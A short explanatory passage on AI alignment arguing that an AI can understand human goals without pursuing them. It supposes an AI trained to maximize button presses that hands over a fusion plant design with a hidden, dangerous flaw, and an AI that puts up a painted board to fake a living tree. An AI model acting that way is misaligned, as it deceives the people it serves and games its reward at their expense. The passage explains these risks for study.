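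Developers of AI systems have to get an AI to understand what people want and also to pursue it. Suppose they have trained an AI to make a person press a button as often as possible, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power station. Even if the AI understands exactly what the person wants, it could supply a design with a dangerous flaw that nobody will notice until after the button has been pressed. Teaching it more about power stations wouldn't help, because its goal would still be to get the button pressed.

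An AI needs grounding to share a human goal about the outside world, but grounding isn't sufficient. Its internal states have to track what the goal concerns closely enough to distinguish real success from false appearances, including ones the AI could create itself. Those states also have to guide what it does. For example, an AI can't aim to keep a tree alive if it can't distinguish a standing tree from a painted board. Even if it can distinguish them, it may still put up the board if its goal is a green picture.
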